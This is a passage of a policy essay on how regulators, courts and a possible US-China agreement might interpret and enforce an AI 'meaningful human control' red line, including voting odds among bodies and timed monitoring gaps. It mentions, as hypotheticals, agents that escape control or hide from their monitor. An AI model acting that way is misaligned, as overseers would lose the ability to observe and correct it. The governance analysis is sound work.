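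Adding more bodies can make a line looser or stricter, depending on how many have to clear an agent. Suppose that an agent has crossed the line and that each of four bodies has a 70 per cent chance of recognising this. If they judge independently and one clearance is enough, the agent will pass 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent, of the time. If all four have to clear it, it will pass 0.3⁴, or less than 1 per cent, of the time. Requiring unanimity also blocks more harmless agents. If each body wrongly condemns a harmless agent 20 per cent of the time, at least one of the four will do so 59 per cent of the time. Real bodies would read the same logs and make some of the same mistakes, so the differences would be smaller.

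### Remedies that Washington and Beijing might accept

A final court would settle the meaning of "control" for everyone, but one government could disable it, as happened to the WTO's Appellate Body. The EU has a milder arrangement, the preliminary reference, in which national courts ask the Court of Justice what a rule means. This works because the member states accept that the answer binds their courts. American courts would not accept being bound in this way. In 2006 the US Supreme Court held that the International Court of Justice's reading of a treaty deserved only "respectful consideration". China is also very unlikely to let foreign judges instruct its courts.

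Under mutual recognition, each country would accept the other's decisions. If this applied to clearances, developers would go to the most lenient regulator, and one mistaken clearance would be valid everywhere. Recognising only findings of breach would be safer, but then a Chinese regulator could stop an American model, or the reverse. The two governments might still recognise each other's test results if each could repeat the tests.

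A shared technical body, like the American and Soviet commission that dealt with radars, is more likely to work. It could settle how to time gaps and how to test whether an agent can hide from its monitor, and each government would still make the final judgment. This would prevent arguments about whether a gap had lasted two minutes or ten, though governments could still disagree about whether ten minutes was too long.

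The least demanding remedy is to require any body that rejects an earlier reading of the red line to name that reading and give its reasons, as the International Court of Justice did with *Tadić*. Developers could then tell whether two verdicts differed because the bodies had different facts, answered different questions or read the words differently. Governments could leave out secret information, but a government that wanted to hide a weak argument would probably claim it was secret.

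I think a US-China agreement could support the technical body and the duty to explain, and perhaps the recognition of test results. It could not support a final court or binding references while each government thinks it might lose an important case. For the most dangerous systems, the agreement could add one narrow promise. If either government found that an agent had escaped control, both would keep similar agents off outside networks for perhaps two weeks while the technical body examined the logs. This would be hard to negotiate, but easier than a court, because neither side would have to accept the other's verdict permanently.

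### One number or several

Writing the whole line in advance would remove some of these disagreements. If all four bodies had to apply the sixty-second annex, the company could no longer use its own limit of an hour, and all four would find the overnight agent in breach. The bodies would then argue about how to apply phrases such as "unable to observe", but codifying the line would still be worthwhile because these arguments are narrower and a technical body could settle many of them.

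This depends on everyone using the same text. If California, the EU and a treaty each had a different precise definition, the conflicts could be worse than with vague ones. Two bodies can read "meaningful human control" in compatible ways if they want to, and the International Law Commission recommends looking to general law especially where a treaty's wording is open to interpretation. But if one definition sets a limit of sixty seconds and another sets an hour, no method of interpretation can reconcile them. A developer could obey both by following the stricter limit, but the regulator with the looser limit would still have to clear an agent that the other had found in violation.
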